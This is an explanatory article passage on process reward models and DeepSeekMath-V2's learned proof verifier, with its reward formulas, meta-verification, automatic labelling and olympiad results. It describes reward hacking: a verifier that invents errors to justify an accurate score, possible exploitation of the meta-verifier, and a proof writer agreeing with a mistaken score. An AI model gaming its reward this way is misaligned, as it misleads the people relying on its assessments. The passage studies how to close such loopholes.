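DeepSeek still saw a use for PRMs in selecting answers, where the policy doesn't adapt to their mistakes. But a PRM used this way has to beat majority voting, which needs no reward model. The four PRMs in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of labels did not. Majority voting over 64 answers raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 71.0% to 86.7%. PRMs have a clearer advantage when there is no short answer to vote on, or when they are used during a search to choose which unfinished solution to continue.

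Step-level judgement remains attractive for agents too. An agent may search, run programs and edit files for dozens of turns before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so a single outcome reward gives little information about which turn went wrong. DeepSeek's objection that steps are hard to define is also weaker for agents, since a search or a tool call has a clear beginning and end. Actions may be easier to judge as well, since two sets of labels in *PRO-Step* agreed much better on searches than on intermediate reasoning.

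Research on process rewards is still active. HiPRAG, which uses process rewards for models that retrieve documents, and TIPS, which rewards individual turns of a search, both appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) proposes a measure of progress for agents, and *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) proposes a new PRM for reinforcement learning more generally. These papers don't show that large laboratories have adopted process rewards again.

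### A verifier for whole proofs

In November 2025, DeepSeek returned to learned judgement of reasoning for problems that answer checks cannot handle. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Many proof problems have no final number to check, and the paper reports that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

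Their verifier is a language model that reads a problem, a proof and a set of grading rules. It summarises any problems it finds and then gives the whole proof one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omissions
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap.

The verifier has to examine the reasoning but doesn't reward each step separately, so a proof earns at most 1 however many steps it has. Rahman and colleagues' most successful reward had the same basic form.

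To train the verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems from online archives of competitions, generated proofs and had mathematical experts score a sample. For an expert score s and a predicted score s′, the verifier earned

1 − |s′ − s|

provided that it used the required format. This left a loophole. If a proof deserved 0.5, the verifier could earn full reward by predicting 0.5 and inventing an error to justify it. Its score would be right, but its criticism would be useless to anyone trying to repair the proof.

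The researchers closed the loophole with a second check, which they call meta-verification. Experts graded some of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used those grades to train a meta-verifier that checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became the product of the format check, the accuracy of its score and the meta-verifier's grade. If the meta-verifier detects an invented error, the verifier now earns little or nothing, even when its score is accurate.

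The average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The improvement is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the meta-verifier that supplied the reward also assigned these grades. A verifier that had learned to exploit the meta-verifier would show the same rise.

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a proof writer. The writer produces a proof, followed by an analysis and score of its own work. If the format is right, its reward is

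0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's own score, and m is the meta-verification grade for the writer's analysis. The table shows the highest possible reward in several cases, with m = 1.

| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
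| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The proof-writing model gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for claiming that a flawed proof is correct, and the highest reward for repairing the flaw before it finishes. An empty proof that the model correctly scores 0 could get a reward of 0.24, but a failed attempt that it scores honestly could get the same. Giving up therefore has no advantage unless failed attempts are harder for the model to score than an empty proof.

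The largest risk is a flawed proof that the verifier scores as 1. The writer can then earn the full reward by agreeing with the mistaken score, and training will make similar proofs more common. Shao and colleagues address this by retraining the verifier on the writer's new proofs. For each proof, they label the data as follows:

1. The verifier analyses the proof several times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a problem, several meta-verification checks vote on whether the problem is real.
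3. If enough analyses with the lowest score survive the vote, the proof receives that score as its label.
4. If no analysis finds a real problem, the label is 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

Repeating the analysis helps a lot if the verifier sometimes detects a flaw. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding it, at least one of eight will find it 57% of the time, and at least one of 64 will find it 99.9% of the time. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, more analyses won't help, and the procedure will label the proof correct. The automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two training rounds. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts, but give no figure.

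The final model earned gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved five of six problems, and on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. They are much stronger evidence than the model's lead over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, which the researchers measured with the same verifier they had used to train the model.

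The competition scores also depended on a very large search. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, a total of 4,096 analyses before the first revision. Each later round could produce 512 revised proofs, and there could be up to 16 rounds. The scores therefore show that training and selection with a learned verifier can work well together, but not how much the verifier contributed as a training reward.
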